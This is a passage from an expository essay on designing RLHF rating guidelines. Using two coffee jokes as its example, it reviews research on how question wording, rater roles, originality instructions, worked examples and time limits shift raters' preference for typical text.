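*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces some of the biases in crowdsourced datasets to the instructions that the datasets' creators wrote, not just to the habits of individual workers. The paper deals with benchmarks for language understanding, so the finding may not apply when raters choose between two replies. It also cites earlier projects that gave workers very little information, to encourage imagination and avoid recurring patterns.

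Examples in rating guidelines could have a similar effect. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher who illustrates "formal" writing with sentences that happen to resemble the output of the researcher's own model. Raters may then use those sentences as a standard and favour that model. Similarly, if every good joke in the guidelines is a stock pun, raters may conclude that good jokes should resemble stock puns.

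Schoch and colleagues describe two other ways researchers can accidentally steer raters. The first is a leading question. "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent, whereas asking how the two compare in fluency does not. Raters may also try to please the researcher. In an earlier experiment they cite, people were more likely to say they preferred one of two devices if they knew their interviewer had developed it, even when it was worse. These examples are reasons for caution, but Schoch and colleagues did not test them, so they don't show how much labels would change.

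The order of the questions has a measured effect on the labels. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task labelling 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone received the same definitions and examples. One version put both labels on a single screen, and the others asked about them separately, in different orders.

Raters who judged hate speech and offensive language on a single screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive, the lowest rates for both. The hate speech figure rose to 33.5% when raters judged every tweet for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. The rate for offensive language was highest, at 59.0%, when all of those judgments came first. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design in practice, because it takes fewer clicks. Raters will probably report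 fewer faults if several are listed on one screen.

The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version of the task. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four models (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those four agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). However, models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions. The task design affected the models, but not simply by teaching each one a different definition of offensive language.

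### Four questions about the same two jokes

A criterion question also determines whose judgment the labels represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles raters can play. In the "extension" role, they try to answer as the developer would. In the "evidence" role, they provide information about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the "authority" role, they are entitled to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

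The two coffee jokes show how the role depends on the question. None of the studies above compared these four questions, so their likely effects on the typicality weight are guesses.

| Question | Whose judgment it collects | What a preference for the stock joke means |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | The rater's | The rater's taste |
| Which is better? | Unclear | Impossible to tell |
| Which would the user want? | The user's, as guessed by the rater | A good guess only if users share the preference |
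| Which follows the guidelines? | The developer's | An error, unless the guidelines favour stock jokes |

**"Which do you prefer?"** is a question about the rater's own taste. A rater who enjoys the mugging joke more because it feels familiar is answering truthfully if they choose it, and a designer who tries to correct that answer is overruling the rater. The designer may still object to how much tuning amplifies that taste.

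Coyne suggests that raters who answer this kind of question could be exercising authority, but only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. Otherwise, their answers are at most evidence about the tastes of the people the developer happened to recruit. People differ in what they find funny, so low agreement between raters is not a fault here. Excluding raters who often disagree with the majority could remove the people who like the gap-year joke.

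**"Which is better?"** doesn't tell raters what role to take, so the labels may mix personal taste with guesses about users and company policy. Coyne calls this mixture "fragmentation" and finds the same problem in the instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, where OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". If most raters choose the mugging joke, the designer can't tell whether they enjoyed it, thought others would enjoy it or considered it the safer choice.

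**"Which would the user want?"** requires raters to predict someone else's preference. A rater who knows nothing about the user may reasonably guess that a familiar joke is safer, so this question could strengthen the preference for typical text. It would work better if the prompt described the user, for instance as a barista who has heard every coffee pun. In Coyne's terms, the answers are evidence about other people's preferences, which raters can provide either because they are good at judging what those people like or because they are a representative sample of them. The designer can check the predictions by showing the same pairs to actual users.

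**"Which follows the guidelines?"** asks raters to apply the developer's judgment. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. It makes sense to test raters in this role against answers the developer has prepared, and a rater who chooses the familiar joke contrary to the guidelines has made a mistake.

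The question only works if the guidelines settle the choice. If they don't cover humour, both coffee jokes comply. Guidelines can rule out irrelevant considerations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, tells raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness. A similar instruction could tell raters to ignore how familiar a joke is, although they may not be able to. Guidelines can also introduce bias. The same document tells raters to give a helpfulness score of zero to responses that lack depth and detail, a rule poorly suited to one-line jokes.

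Telling raters what their answers are for can also change the labels. Coyne notes that asking raters what the system should be allowed to produce invites them to decide how it behaves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. A rater might therefore laugh at the gap-year joke but choose the mugging joke because it seems more suitable for a chatbot.

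Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate judgments and choosing a suitable role for each, instead of using one question to cover everything. For the coffee jokes, trained raters could first check whether both replies comply with the guidelines, and a broader group could then say which one they prefer. Using different people for the two steps would keep the compliance check from influencing the preference judgments. Splitting the task adds a round of rating, however, and the labels would still reflect the second group's preference for familiar jokes.

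## Asking raters to value originality

A designer who wants raters to stop favouring stock text could ask them to favour original text. Psychologists have tried this with people choosing among ideas. In *The Selection of Creative Ideas after Individual Idea Generation*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2010) report that people picked more original ideas when asked for creative or original ones. But these people were less satisfied, and their picks scored lower for effectiveness. Neither crossing out unsuitable ideas nor rating every idea before choosing improved the picks.

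Participants in these experiments chose among short proposals rather than chatbot replies, and nobody measured how typical the proposals were. A designer can therefore use the results to decide what kind of instruction to try, but not to predict how much it would lower the typicality weight.

### Asking for creative ideas instead of the best ones

*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), a doctoral thesis, describes experiments with the same methods in detail, although it scores ideas for feasibility instead of effectiveness. In the experiment closest to a rater's job, 85 students read the same 50 ideas for improving the teaching in a psychology department. Half were told to pick the four best ideas and half the four most creative. Two judges had already scored every idea for originality from 1 to 5, and the 50 ideas averaged 2.18. The "most creative" picks averaged 2.78. The "best"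 picks averaged 1.96, so students who looked for good ideas chose less original ones than they would have by picking at random.

The students could recognise original ideas. When they scored the 50 ideas themselves, their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they didn't treat originality as part of what makes an idea good. Students who said they had tried to pick the best ideas also tended to say they had looked for feasible and desirable ones, not original ones. If raters think the same way, a rater asked "which is better?" may notice that the gap-year joke is fresher than the mugging joke but give it no credit for that.

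The students who picked creative ideas were less satisfied with the quality of their picks (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.27). Raters asked to value originality will probably be less satisfied too, but that wouldn't prove their labels are bad.

The feasibility of the creative picks depended on the order of the tasks. Half the students scored all 50 ideas for originality, feasibility and desirability before choosing. In that half, the creative picks were less feasible than the "best" picks (2.73 against 3.13). Among students who chose first, there was almost no difference (2.85 against 2.87). Rietzschel suggests that scoring made students more aware of a conflict between originality and feasibility, so they looked for ideas that were original and impractical. If so, asking raters to score usefulness and originality just before the final choice could make them sacrifice more usefulness than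 they need to.

Asking for originality and feasibility together worked less well. In another experiment, 55 students spent 15 minutes writing down their own ideas and then picked the best one. Some read that a good idea is "both original (innovative and unusual) and practically feasible", and the rest got no definition. Those who read the definition said originality mattered more to them than the others did (3.31 out of 5 against 2.72), but their picks were not significantly more original. Having students cross out their weaker ideas first didn't help either. It left them about ten ideas to choose from, compared with six when students marked their good ideas, but the final picks were no better. An earlier experiment in the thesis, with ready-made lists of ideas, also found no benefit from naming the criteria.

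Rietzschel's explanation is that people see originality and feasibility as opposites and fall back on feasibility when told to pursue both. This may be right, but the experiment with 55 students supports it only weakly. The published averages imply that the definition raised the originality of the picks by about 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. The true effect could be zero, or it could be as large as the gain in the thesis's last experiment, where the instruction clearly worked.

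In that last experiment, 102 students wrote ideas for 20 minutes and picked one. Half had to write and choose ideas that were as original as possible. The others had to draw on their own experience as students. The picks averaged 2.64 for originality in the first group and 2.12 in the second, with no significant difference in feasibility. Neither group had neutral instructions, so some of the gap could come from the request to draw on experience. That part is probably small, because the second group's picks were about as original as their ideas in general.

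The same experiment also varied the topic. Students who had a narrow topic (improving lectures) wrote more original ideas than students who had a broad one (improving the whole programme), but they did not pick more original ones. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2014) stress in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that only the creativity instruction led people to choose more creative ideas. This result suggests that even if developers sampled more varied replies from the model, many raters would still pick the ordinary ones.

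### When people expect to use what they choose

Even a plain request for originality can lose most of its effect if people are thinking about what happens next. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* (van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans, 2022) reports an experiment with 403 children aged 10 to 13 in Dutch primary schools. Every child had to choose the most original ideas from a list of 20 for improving a toy elephant. Half expected to build the ideas they chose out of paper, string, magnets and similar materials, while the other half knew they would build something else.

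Children who expected to build the elephant chose ideas that were 1.16 points easier to make, on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points less original. These figures come from the children's own ratings, and the experts' ratings showed the same pattern. Because easy ideas also tend to be unoriginal, a further analysis separated the two qualities. Among children who would not have to build their choice, each extra point of originality raised the odds of choosing an idea by 20%. Among those who would, the implied rise was only about 3%, so expecting to build the idea almost cancelled the effect of the instruction.

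A rater doesn't have to build anything, so the effect on ratings could be much smaller. But raters who think their choice decides what a chatbot will tell everyone may also start looking for the practical, safe option. Blair and Mumford, cited in the children's study, found similar behaviour in adults: managers concerned with carrying out ideas preferred unoriginal ones. A guideline could ask raters to judge whether a joke suits this one user, rather than whether it would make a good standard answer. Designers can test this easily by giving the instruction to a random half of the raters.

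The study also offers a better way to ask about originality. The researchers asked the children how many children out of ten would have come up with an idea, rather than how original it was. A pilot study had shown that children judged originality more accurately this way. A designer could similarly ask raters, "If ten chatbots answered this prompt, how many would tell this joke?" Raters who have read a lot of chatbot text can make a reasonable guess, and the designer can check it by giving the prompt to ten chatbots. However, the answer measures only how rare a joke is, and a joke can be rare because it isn't funny.

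### How the question changes the meaning of difficulty

Asking raters to value originality may change how they interpret the feeling that a text is hard to read. People often like what is easy to process, but in a review of several decades of research, Schwarz et al. (2021) argue that ease has no fixed meaning. People notice that something feels easy or hard without knowing why, so they explain the feeling with whatever belief the question brings to mind. In experiments the review describes, people asked whether they had seen an item before took ease as a sign that they had, while those asked how long an item had been on the screen took it as a sign that the item had been there longer.

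A rater asked "which joke is better?" may judge the gap-year joke worse because it takes a moment to understand. Asking "which joke is more original?" brings to mind the belief that new things are harder to take in than familiar ones, so the same effort could count in the joke's favour. Cho and Schwarz (2006) applied this reasoning to new products in *If I Don't Understand It, It Must Be New*.

In *The Role of Processing Fluency in Product Innovativeness Judgment*, Cho (2013) printed a review of a new product in either a clear font or one that was hard to read. The hard-to-read font made the product seem more innovative, but only to people low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Raters who put the least thought into the task may therefore be the most likely to mistake difficulty in reading for originality.

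The order of the questions also mattered. Some participants judged how innovative the product was before saying what they thought of it, and others did the reverse. Cho's results suggest that once people have attributed the difficulty to innovation, they may stop judging the product more harshly for it. Asking raters about originality before asking which reply they prefer might therefore lead them to penalize demanding text less, but also to excuse bad writing.

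Text that is hard to read can even make a product more appealing. Pocheptsova, Labroo and Dhar (2010), in *When Products Feel Special*, showed 119 students an advertisement for a cheese and asked how likely they were to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some saw an everyday cheese for quesadillas and others saw a gourmet cheese for special occasions. A grey, embossed font that was hard to read lowered interest in the everyday cheese from 5.45 to 4.24 and raised interest in the gourmet cheese from 2.78 to 4.21. The researchers argue that people want everyday food to be familiar and special food to be rare, and that a hard-to-read font makes a product feel rare.

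In a later experiment, 67 students solved a word puzzle that contained either everyday words like "common" and "daily" or rarity words like "unique" and "rare". They then all read an advertisement for the same cheese. After the everyday words, students rated the cheese higher when the advertisement was easy to read (4.79 against 3.38), but after the rarity words, they rated it higher when the advertisement was hard to read (4.80 against 4.05). If a few words in a puzzle can change which version leads to higher ratings, the word "original" in a criterion question might have a similar effect. The evidence is fairly weak because the groups were small and the preference for the hard version after the rarity words fell just short of statistical significance, even on the more lenient one-tailed test.

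A reversal like this would lower the typicality weight for the wrong reason. Convoluted wording is often unrelated to the idea it expresses, just as the font was unrelated to the cheese. A base model assigns low probability to both awkward phrasing and fresh ideas, so a regression on log-likelihood can't distinguish raters who reward one from raters who reward the other.

Warning people why a text is hard to read can help. When Pocheptsova and colleagues advertised chocolate truffles, students who thought of truffles as a treat for special occasions were more interested when the font was hard to read (5.90 against 4.08). With a note that the font might make the text difficult to read, their interest was only 4.15. Guidelines for raters could say that clumsy or confusing wording is not a sign of originality. Raters may find this warning harder to use because they can't blame the difficulty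 on an outside cause such as a font or background music.

Schwarz et al. also give a reason to put originality in the question itself, not only in training beforehand. Experimenters can teach people over many trials what ease or difficulty means, but people don't seem to apply the lesson in new settings. A belief is more likely to guide every judgment if the question brings it to mind.

### Examples and training

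Most guidelines include worked examples, so it seems natural to include one of an original reply. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples make people better at judging originality. The 72 raters, who all had degrees in science or engineering, each scored about a dozen student solutions to problems such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. Before scoring, 37 of the raters saw three other solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5.

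The examples did not significantly improve accuracy. Raters' scores had a correlation of 0.47 with those of an earlier panel of experts when raters saw examples, and 0.44 when they didn't. But the examples did change what raters treated as original. Their originality scores depended less on how far a solution was from everyday ideas and seemed to depend more on how clever it was, although the second change was not significant. Raters who saw examples also made fewer comparisons when explaining their scores. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that raters without examples had to search their memories for something to compare each solution with, which drew their attention to how unusual it was.

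Designers should therefore choose examples for the standard they set, and not expect them to make raters more accurate. A useful set might include a plainly worded reply with a fresh idea, marked high, and a bizarre reply that makes no sense, marked low. Designers should also change the examples from time to time. If the gap-year joke is the only original joke in the guidelines, raters may start to reward any joke that compares a drink to a young adult, which would train the model to repeat that kind of joke.

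Examples that improve a language model's scores may do little for human raters, so testing them on a model first could be misleading. In the same study, examples raised the correlation with the experts' scores for two small models, from 0.60 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.67 to 0.76 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the models also almost stopped distinguishing between originality, rarity, cleverness and distance from everyday ideas, and some of the correlations between these scores reached 0.99. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

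Another option is to have raters think about originality in more detail before they judge it. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, asked 181 students to play a manager at an advertising agency. The students read emails among the members of six teams and rated the originality of each team's campaign from 1 to 5. The researchers had written the campaigns to have low, medium or high originality. The students' ratings of the highly original campaigns were off by an average of 1.23 points, usually because they were too low. The average error was 0.83 points for campaigns of medium originality and 0.91 points for those of low originality.

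The researchers conclude that people underrate highly original work, but some of that work may not have been very original. In the emails they reproduce for a "highly original" health club campaign, the team proposes discounts and gift points for members who bring in friends, so a student who rated it 3 may have been right.

Some of the students wrote a paragraph or two about the originality of each team's idea before rating it. Others wrote about the team's overall performance or wrote nothing. Half of all the students also completed about an hour and a half of training on what makes teams creative. Neither the writing nor the training had a significant effect overall, but both seemed to help in particular combinations. When the emails contained no irrelevant chatter, students who had written about originality misjudged the highly original campaigns by 0.91 points, compared with 1.29 in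 the other conditions. Without the training, writing about originality reduced the error from 1.28 to 1.06, but each of those averages has a standard error of about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Asking raters to write one sentence on what is new in each reply seems worth trying on short texts, but training of this length does not. The benefit of the note may disappear with long replies, where padding would act like the irrelevant emails. The designer should not replace the note with a score to save time, because scoring every idea beforehand did not make the students in Rietzschel's experiment choose more original ideas.

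### How strong the instruction should be

An originality instruction can succeed even if raters like familiar text as much as ever, because credit for originality can offset the preference. Suppose raters give a reply credit ω for each point of originality, and replies lose s points of originality on average for each extra nat of log-likelihood per token. A regression that leaves out originality will then find a typicality weight of roughly

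α_measured ≈ α − ω × s

If α is 0.57, as in HelpSteer, and we use invented values of 0.8 for ω and 0.5 for s, the measured weight falls to 0.17. A designer can estimate ω and s by having a separate group score the replies for originality.

With a larger ω, the measured weight α could drop below zero, and tuning would magnify the negative weight too. If β is 0.1 and the reward depends on the log-likelihood of the whole reply, a weight of −0.1 makes the exponent γ = 1 + α/β zero. The tuned model would then be as likely to tell a very odd joke as a common one, if raters found both equally useful. Below −0.1, it would favour the oddest jokes. Designers should therefore aim for a weight near zero and treat a clearly negative one as a warning.

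The instruction to value originality also suits only prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a coffee joke, and not prompts such as a request for a medicine's dosage. Raters who have just spent an hour rewarding originality may keep rewarding it when they reach the second kind of prompt, so it is safer to put the two kinds in separate batches with separate guidelines.

### Three ways to write it

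The mildest version uses originality only to break ties:

> Choose the reply that serves the user better. If you can't say which one does, choose the one whose idea you would be less likely to get from another chatbot. Unusual wording alone does not count.

This version puts usefulness first, so raters never have to trade usefulness against originality, and it affects pairs in which typicality would otherwise decide the outcome. How much it helps depends on how often raters declare a tie. Suppose the more typical of two equally good replies normally wins 64% of the time. If raters declare a tie in 30% of such pairs and choose the less typical reply in 80% of those ties, the more typical reply's share of wins falls to about 51%. If they declare a tie in only 10% of pairs, it falls to about 60%.

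Raters will probably seldom apply the second sentence of the instruction. The mugging joke feels slightly better because it is easy to take in, so they choose it. To check for this, the designer can add a box for raters to tick when they use the tie-breaker, and include pairs that a separate panel has judged equal. If raters rarely tick the box on those pairs and still prefer the typical reply, the instruction is not changing the judgments it was meant to change. Raters who guess that the designer wants originality may make the opposite mistake and tick the box even when one reply is plainly better.

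A stronger version names originality as a criterion and gives it a weight:

> Score each reply from 0 to 4 for usefulness and from 0 to 4 for originality. Usefulness counts for three quarters of the result and originality for one quarter. A reply can use plain words and still be original.

The designer should calculate the totals, because few raters will consistently apply a weight of one quarter to originality in their heads. If both coffee jokes score 3 for usefulness, and the mugging joke scores 1 for originality and the gap-year joke 3, their totals are 2.5 and 3.0. A nonsensical joke that scores 1 for usefulness and 4 for originality totals 1.75, less than either. Keeping the scores separate also lets the designer change the weight later without collecting new labels.

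Asking raters to choose responses that are both original and useful may not change what they pick. In Rietzschel's results, there was no detectable difference between the choices of students who had to find ideas that were both original and feasible and those of the other students. Scoring originality and usefulness separately avoids the need to combine them in one choice, but a good first impression can still raise both scores. Having different people score each one might help.

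The instruction has probably failed if raters say they valued originality but their choices don't show it. The students who read the double definition said originality mattered more to them, but their choices hardly reflected this. The designer can ask raters at the end how much weight they gave to originality, and compare their answers with how well an independent panel's originality scores predict their labels. If the raters' own usefulness and originality scores rise and fall together across nearly all replies, they are probably giving one overall impression twice.

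The strongest version asks about nothing else:

> Which reply contains the more original idea? Ignore which one you would rather receive. Do not choose a reply because it is confusing, ornate or hard to follow.

Asking raters to value originality probably has the largest effect, because it is closest to the instruction that raised originality by about 0.8 points on Rietzschel's list of 50 ideas. It is also the most likely to lead raters to reward odd or careless text. Raters who want to give the designer what the question seems to ask for may look for signs of creativity, such as metaphors, rare words or a strange format, instead of comparing the ideas.

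Planted pairs can expose both problems. One pair could set the mugging joke against "An espresso walks into a ladder and becomes Tuesday", which is unusual but isn't a joke. Raters who choose that line are rewarding nonsense. Another pair could set the gap-year joke against a florid retelling of the mugging joke, with a trembling cup and a weary detective. Raters who choose the retelling are rewarding decoration. Across the whole set, a negative weight on typicality together with a smaller weight on quality would suggest the same problems.

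Labels from this version should not be the only training data for a reward model, because they contain no information about whether a reply is good. Dividing the task, as Coyne recommends, would help here too. One group of raters would remove replies that are wrong, incoherent or off the subject, and a second group would choose the most original of the rest. The first group should apply a lenient standard, because if they can also reject replies merely for being strange, they will remove the gap-year joke before the second group can choose it.

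## Setting the time allowed per judgment

Experiments on choice give conflicting evidence about whether more time would lower or raise the typicality weight. In some experiments, people in a hurry choose what is familiar, so more time should lower the weight. Generous time limits also seem better because raters can't reward a fresh idea that they haven't read or haven't had time to understand. But in other experiments, people who think carefully talk themselves out of original choices, so more time could raise the weight.

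The experiments used games, short proposals and pictures, and several varied something other than the time allowed. A designer can use them to decide which time limits to test, but not to predict how much the typicality weight would change.

### Haste and the familiar option

Litt, Reich and colleagues (2011), in *Pressure and Perverse Flights to Familiarity*, ran two experiments that support the first prediction. In the first experiment, people chose between a shorter, unfamiliar task and a longer one that felt familiar for an incidental reason. Time pressure made people choose the longer task more often, and they then felt more stress while doing it. They chose the familiar task even though the other would have saved them time.

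*The Hidden Risks of Opting for the Familiar*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the second experiment, which used a points target instead of a time limit. Participants played Math Tower, a dull and difficult arithmetic game. They then chose between Puzzle Castle, whose logo resembled Math Tower's, and Word Forest, whose logo did not. They knew Puzzle Castle offered fewer points. People who needed a certain score for a chance at a $50 gift card were still more likely to pick Puzzle Castle, and scored worse as a result. Without that pressure, people tended to avoid the game that reminded them of Math Tower.

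Only the first of these experiments is about time, and in both, people were choosing what to do next. A familiar task can feel safer when you have to do it yourself, but a rater risks nothing by picking the gap-year joke. Still, the first experiment is better evidence about deadlines than the scarcity studies by Antonoplis and Chen, because its participants were under time pressure.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments on how readily people accept an option that applies unless they change it. Defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and trivial or no influence when they had longer. The pattern held when the researchers pooled these experiments with four pilot studies. A rater in a hurry may accept a stock joke in the same way, as the answer that needs no further thought, although a stock joke isn't a default in this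 sense. A more certain lesson is that a rating screen should never have one of the two replies already selected.

### Deliberation and original ideas

Zhu, Ritter, Müller and Dijksterhuis (2017) found support for the opposite prediction. As Wronska (2020) explains in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here’s a way to overcome this*, the researchers gave people 18 ideas for encouraging train travel and asked them to pick the six most creative. Participants knew that a creative idea had to be both original and useful. Half had to choose by intuition and half by careful analysis.

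The intuitive group worked faster and chose more original ideas, with no loss of usefulness. The analytical group's choices were no more original than the average idea on the list. The same team found the same result in a second experiment that reversed the order in which people scored the ideas and chose among them.

Wronska points out that neither experiment had a neutral control group, so intuition may have helped or analysis may have hurt.

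Zhu and colleagues changed how people thought, which in turn changed how quickly they decided. People who trust their intuition stop when they feel sure, but a countdown may force raters to stop before then. The experiments therefore don't show that a short time limit would make raters choose more original replies.

The two sets of results may differ because the participants were answering different questions. Litt and colleagues' participants were choosing what to do, and a quick reaction may favour the familiar option there, whereas Zhu and colleagues' participants were looking for creative ideas, where it may favour whatever stands out. If so, a short limit would do more harm when raters are asked "which reply is better?" than when they are asked "which reply contains the more original idea?" Anyone who changes both the question and the time limit should test every combination of the two,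 not just the old version against the new one.

### When thinking makes a difficult text more appealing

The effect of extra time also depends on what people do with it. Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, propose that people can like something in two ways. They first feel an automatic pleasure or displeasure that comes from processing fluency. Some people then make an effort to understand the thing, and they find it interesting if the effort makes it easier to understand, but may end up confused or bored if it doesn't.

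The theory predicts that a rater reading the coffee jokes will enjoy the mugging joke at once and feel slightly put off by the gap-year joke. A few more seconds help the gap-year joke if the rater uses them to work it out, but they don't help "An espresso walks into a ladder and becomes Tuesday", which has no meaning to work out. A longer limit should therefore help unusual replies that make sense on reflection without helping nonsense, which is the effect a designer would most want from it.

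However, people enter the second stage only if they are both able and motivated to make the effort. A longer limit gives raters more time, but a rater who has already settled on the mugging joke has little reason to use it.

Graf and Landwehr tested the theory in 2017 with 424 people and nine abstract pictures that varied in how easy they were to process. One group rated the pictures on gut reaction, while the other thought up a title for each picture before rating it. Theea second group reported thinking more intensively about the pictures, at 5.92 out of 7 compared with 4.47. People got more pleasure from the easier pictures, and they became interested in difficult ones when the effort of finding a title made those pictures easier to process.

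A second study is closer to the case of text because it used bicycles, chairs and lamps whose designs varied in how typical they were. People found typical chairs and lamps attractive because the designs were pleasing, especially when people reacted quickly. When people thought harder, unusual designs could become more attractive because they were interesting. But pleasure affected attractiveness more than interest did. If the same is true of replies, thinking harder would weaken raters' preference for typical text but probably not reverse it.

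*When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) reports a similar pattern for portraits. Among viewers with little experience of art, thinking about the pictures seemed to increase liking only for the mentally challenging ones.

Thinking up a title for a picture makes people try to understand it, whereas analysing which ideas would work can make them look for faults. This could be why deliberation helped difficult pictures but not original ideas about trains. If so, raters with plenty of time would need some direction. Asking "What is the joke here?" should help the gap-year joke more than asking "What could go wrong if a chatbot told this joke?"

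### Seventy-two pairs in twenty minutes

*Errors in Idea Evaluation* (Blair and Mumford, 2007) came closer to a rater's task because it had people choose between two ideas at a time, with or without a deadline. The participants were 165 psychology students, who played members of a charitable foundation looking for new and useful projects to fund.

An earlier group of 210 students had written the ideas. Four doctoral students scored each idea from 1 to 5 on twelve attributes, including originality, risk and ease of understanding. In each of the 72 pairs, one idea scored above 4 on one attribute, and the other scored below 2 on it but high on at least one other attribute. Every idea scored above 3 for usefulness, so the students comparing the ideas rarely had to choose between an original idea and a sensible one.

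Some students had 20 minutes and others had no time limit. Twenty minutes allows about 17 seconds per pair, or slightly less if that time included drawing up the shortlist at the end.

Students chose original ideas 40% of the time, compared with an average of 48% across all twelve attributes. Risky ideas did about as badly (41%), and only ideas with complete descriptions did worse (33%). Students favoured ideas that fitted social norms (57%) and ideas that were easy to understand (53%).

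The deadline made no reliable difference. Students chose original ideas 39.5% of the time with the deadline and 41.2% without it. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about one. The test of whether the deadline changed the whole pattern of preferences was not significant (p = 0.10). The deadline also does not seem to have made students more likely to choose ideas that were easy to understand. They chose these 53.2% of the time without the deadline, and the overall average implies nearly the same figure with it.

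Blair and Mumford nevertheless conclude in their abstract that original and risky ideas did better when time pressure was high and the criteria were not especially strict. This conclusion rests on the shortlists students made after judging the pairs, when they went back to all 144 ideas and listed the ones they would recommend for funding. Some had to list five, and the others could list as many as they wanted.

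The article omits some of the figures needed to check the claim, but the averages it reports are enough to estimate them. The table gives the share of original ideas that students listed and the average share across all attributes. "About" marks the estimated figures.

| Condition | Original ideas | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no deadline | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| Any number, 20 minutes | about 6.1% | 6.2% |
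| Five ideas, no deadline | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Five ideas, 20 minutes | about 3.2% | about 3.3% |

The deadline brought original ideas up to the average in both groups, so the claim about originality holds in relative terms. But in the group with loose criteria, which the abstract singles out, students under time pressure listed fewer original ideas than students without it. Original ideas rose relative to that group's average only because students cut other kinds of idea even more. The claim about risky ideas has less support, since students with loose criteria and a deadline listed 5.1% of the risky ideas, below that group's average of 6.2%.

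Some of the printed numbers also look wrong. For the five-idea group under time pressure, the article reports a rate of 9.9% for ideas with complete descriptions and interprets it as a preference, but its other averages imply 0.9%. The mistake seems to have raised the printed average for that group to 4.1%, so the table uses a reconstructed figure.

Blair and Mumford think that people actively screen out original ideas and that time pressure interrupts this screening. The shortlist results are compatible with this. Random picking would also bring every kind of idea closer to the average. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because students under time pressure still favoured ideas that would benefit many people (6.5%, compared with an average of 4.8%).

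The pair stage is the better guide for preference labels, because a rater has to choose one of two replies and can't respond to a deadline by choosing fewer. Its results suggest that a moderately tight limit on short texts has little effect on how often raters choose original ideas. They are less informative about long replies, because 17 seconds is enough to read two brief proposals but not two essays.

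### How raters read two replies

Raters of chatbot text often decide before they finish reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters read and for how long by blurring the text and having raters uncover it with the mouse. Three hundred people each chose the more helpful reply in ten pairs. A prompt and its two replies together averaged 356 words.

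Raters seldom skipped the opening of a reply, but they skipped more words towards the end. They skipped about 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the weaker reply early and stop reading it. That saves time when the reply is plainly bad, but if a reply opens awkwardly and has its best idea in the last paragraph, the rater may reject it before reaching that idea.

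Raters re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. In 38% of trials they returned to the reply they ended up choosing, and in 25% to the one they rejected. Among the raters who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen reply last, apparently to confirm the decision. If a rater's first impression favours the typical reply, this second look may only strengthen that impression.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed read more slowly and switched more often between the two replies. Pairs who disagreed averaged 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. Both groups uncovered almost the same share of the words, so skimming did not obviously make the labels less consistent. However, agreement doesn't show that raters judged well, since raters who all stop early and pick the conventional reply will also agree.

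Raters read at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and answered six questions about every pair. The slowest took a median of 418 seconds per pair. The fastest, an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace, took 108. The researchers kept this person's answers, and leaving them out would have changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. A rule that automatically removed fast raters would have excluded the most experienced reader in the group.

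The same stories provide a small check on whether unhurried readers favour typical text. In all 60 pairs, the story by the model trained for step-by-step reasoning was the less predictable one, as measured by a language model. Readers preferred that story in 55% of their choices. They favoured it when GPT-5 had written it and tended to reject it when DeepSeek-R1 had, but none of these overall preferences was clearly different from chance. The stories in each pair also differed in quality and style, so the result doesn't rule out a positive typicality weight. It suggests that a preference for predictable text is hard to see when readers have plenty of time and the stories differ in other ways.

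### Why recorded times can't replace an experiment

The time a rater takes depends partly on the pair, so checking whether slow judgments favoured typical replies would not by itself show how time affects that preference. Raters spend longer choosing between two coffee jokes of equal merit than between a joke and an error message, and they also disagree more about the two jokes. The difficulty of the pairs may also explain the slow reading that de Langis and colleagues observed among disagreeing raters. A shorter time limit would not make those pairs easier to judge.

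Raters may also be slow because they are careful, tired, distracted or unfamiliar with the subject, and each of these could affect their choices. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* adds that people differ in how well they cope with time pressure and tend to choose work that suits them. If a project becomes known for its tight deadlines, raters who dislike rushing may leave, and this change in the pool of raters will change the labels.

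To measure a time limit's effect, the designer has to assign it at random and compare all raters in each group, including those who often ran out of time. Dropping unfinished judgments would remove slow readers and long replies from only one group. The designer can then use the regression with interaction terms for likelihood and quality to distinguish a real change in the typicality weight from noisier labels.

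A short limit on long replies combines two effects, because raters have less text to go on and less time to think about it. The designer can separate them with three groups:
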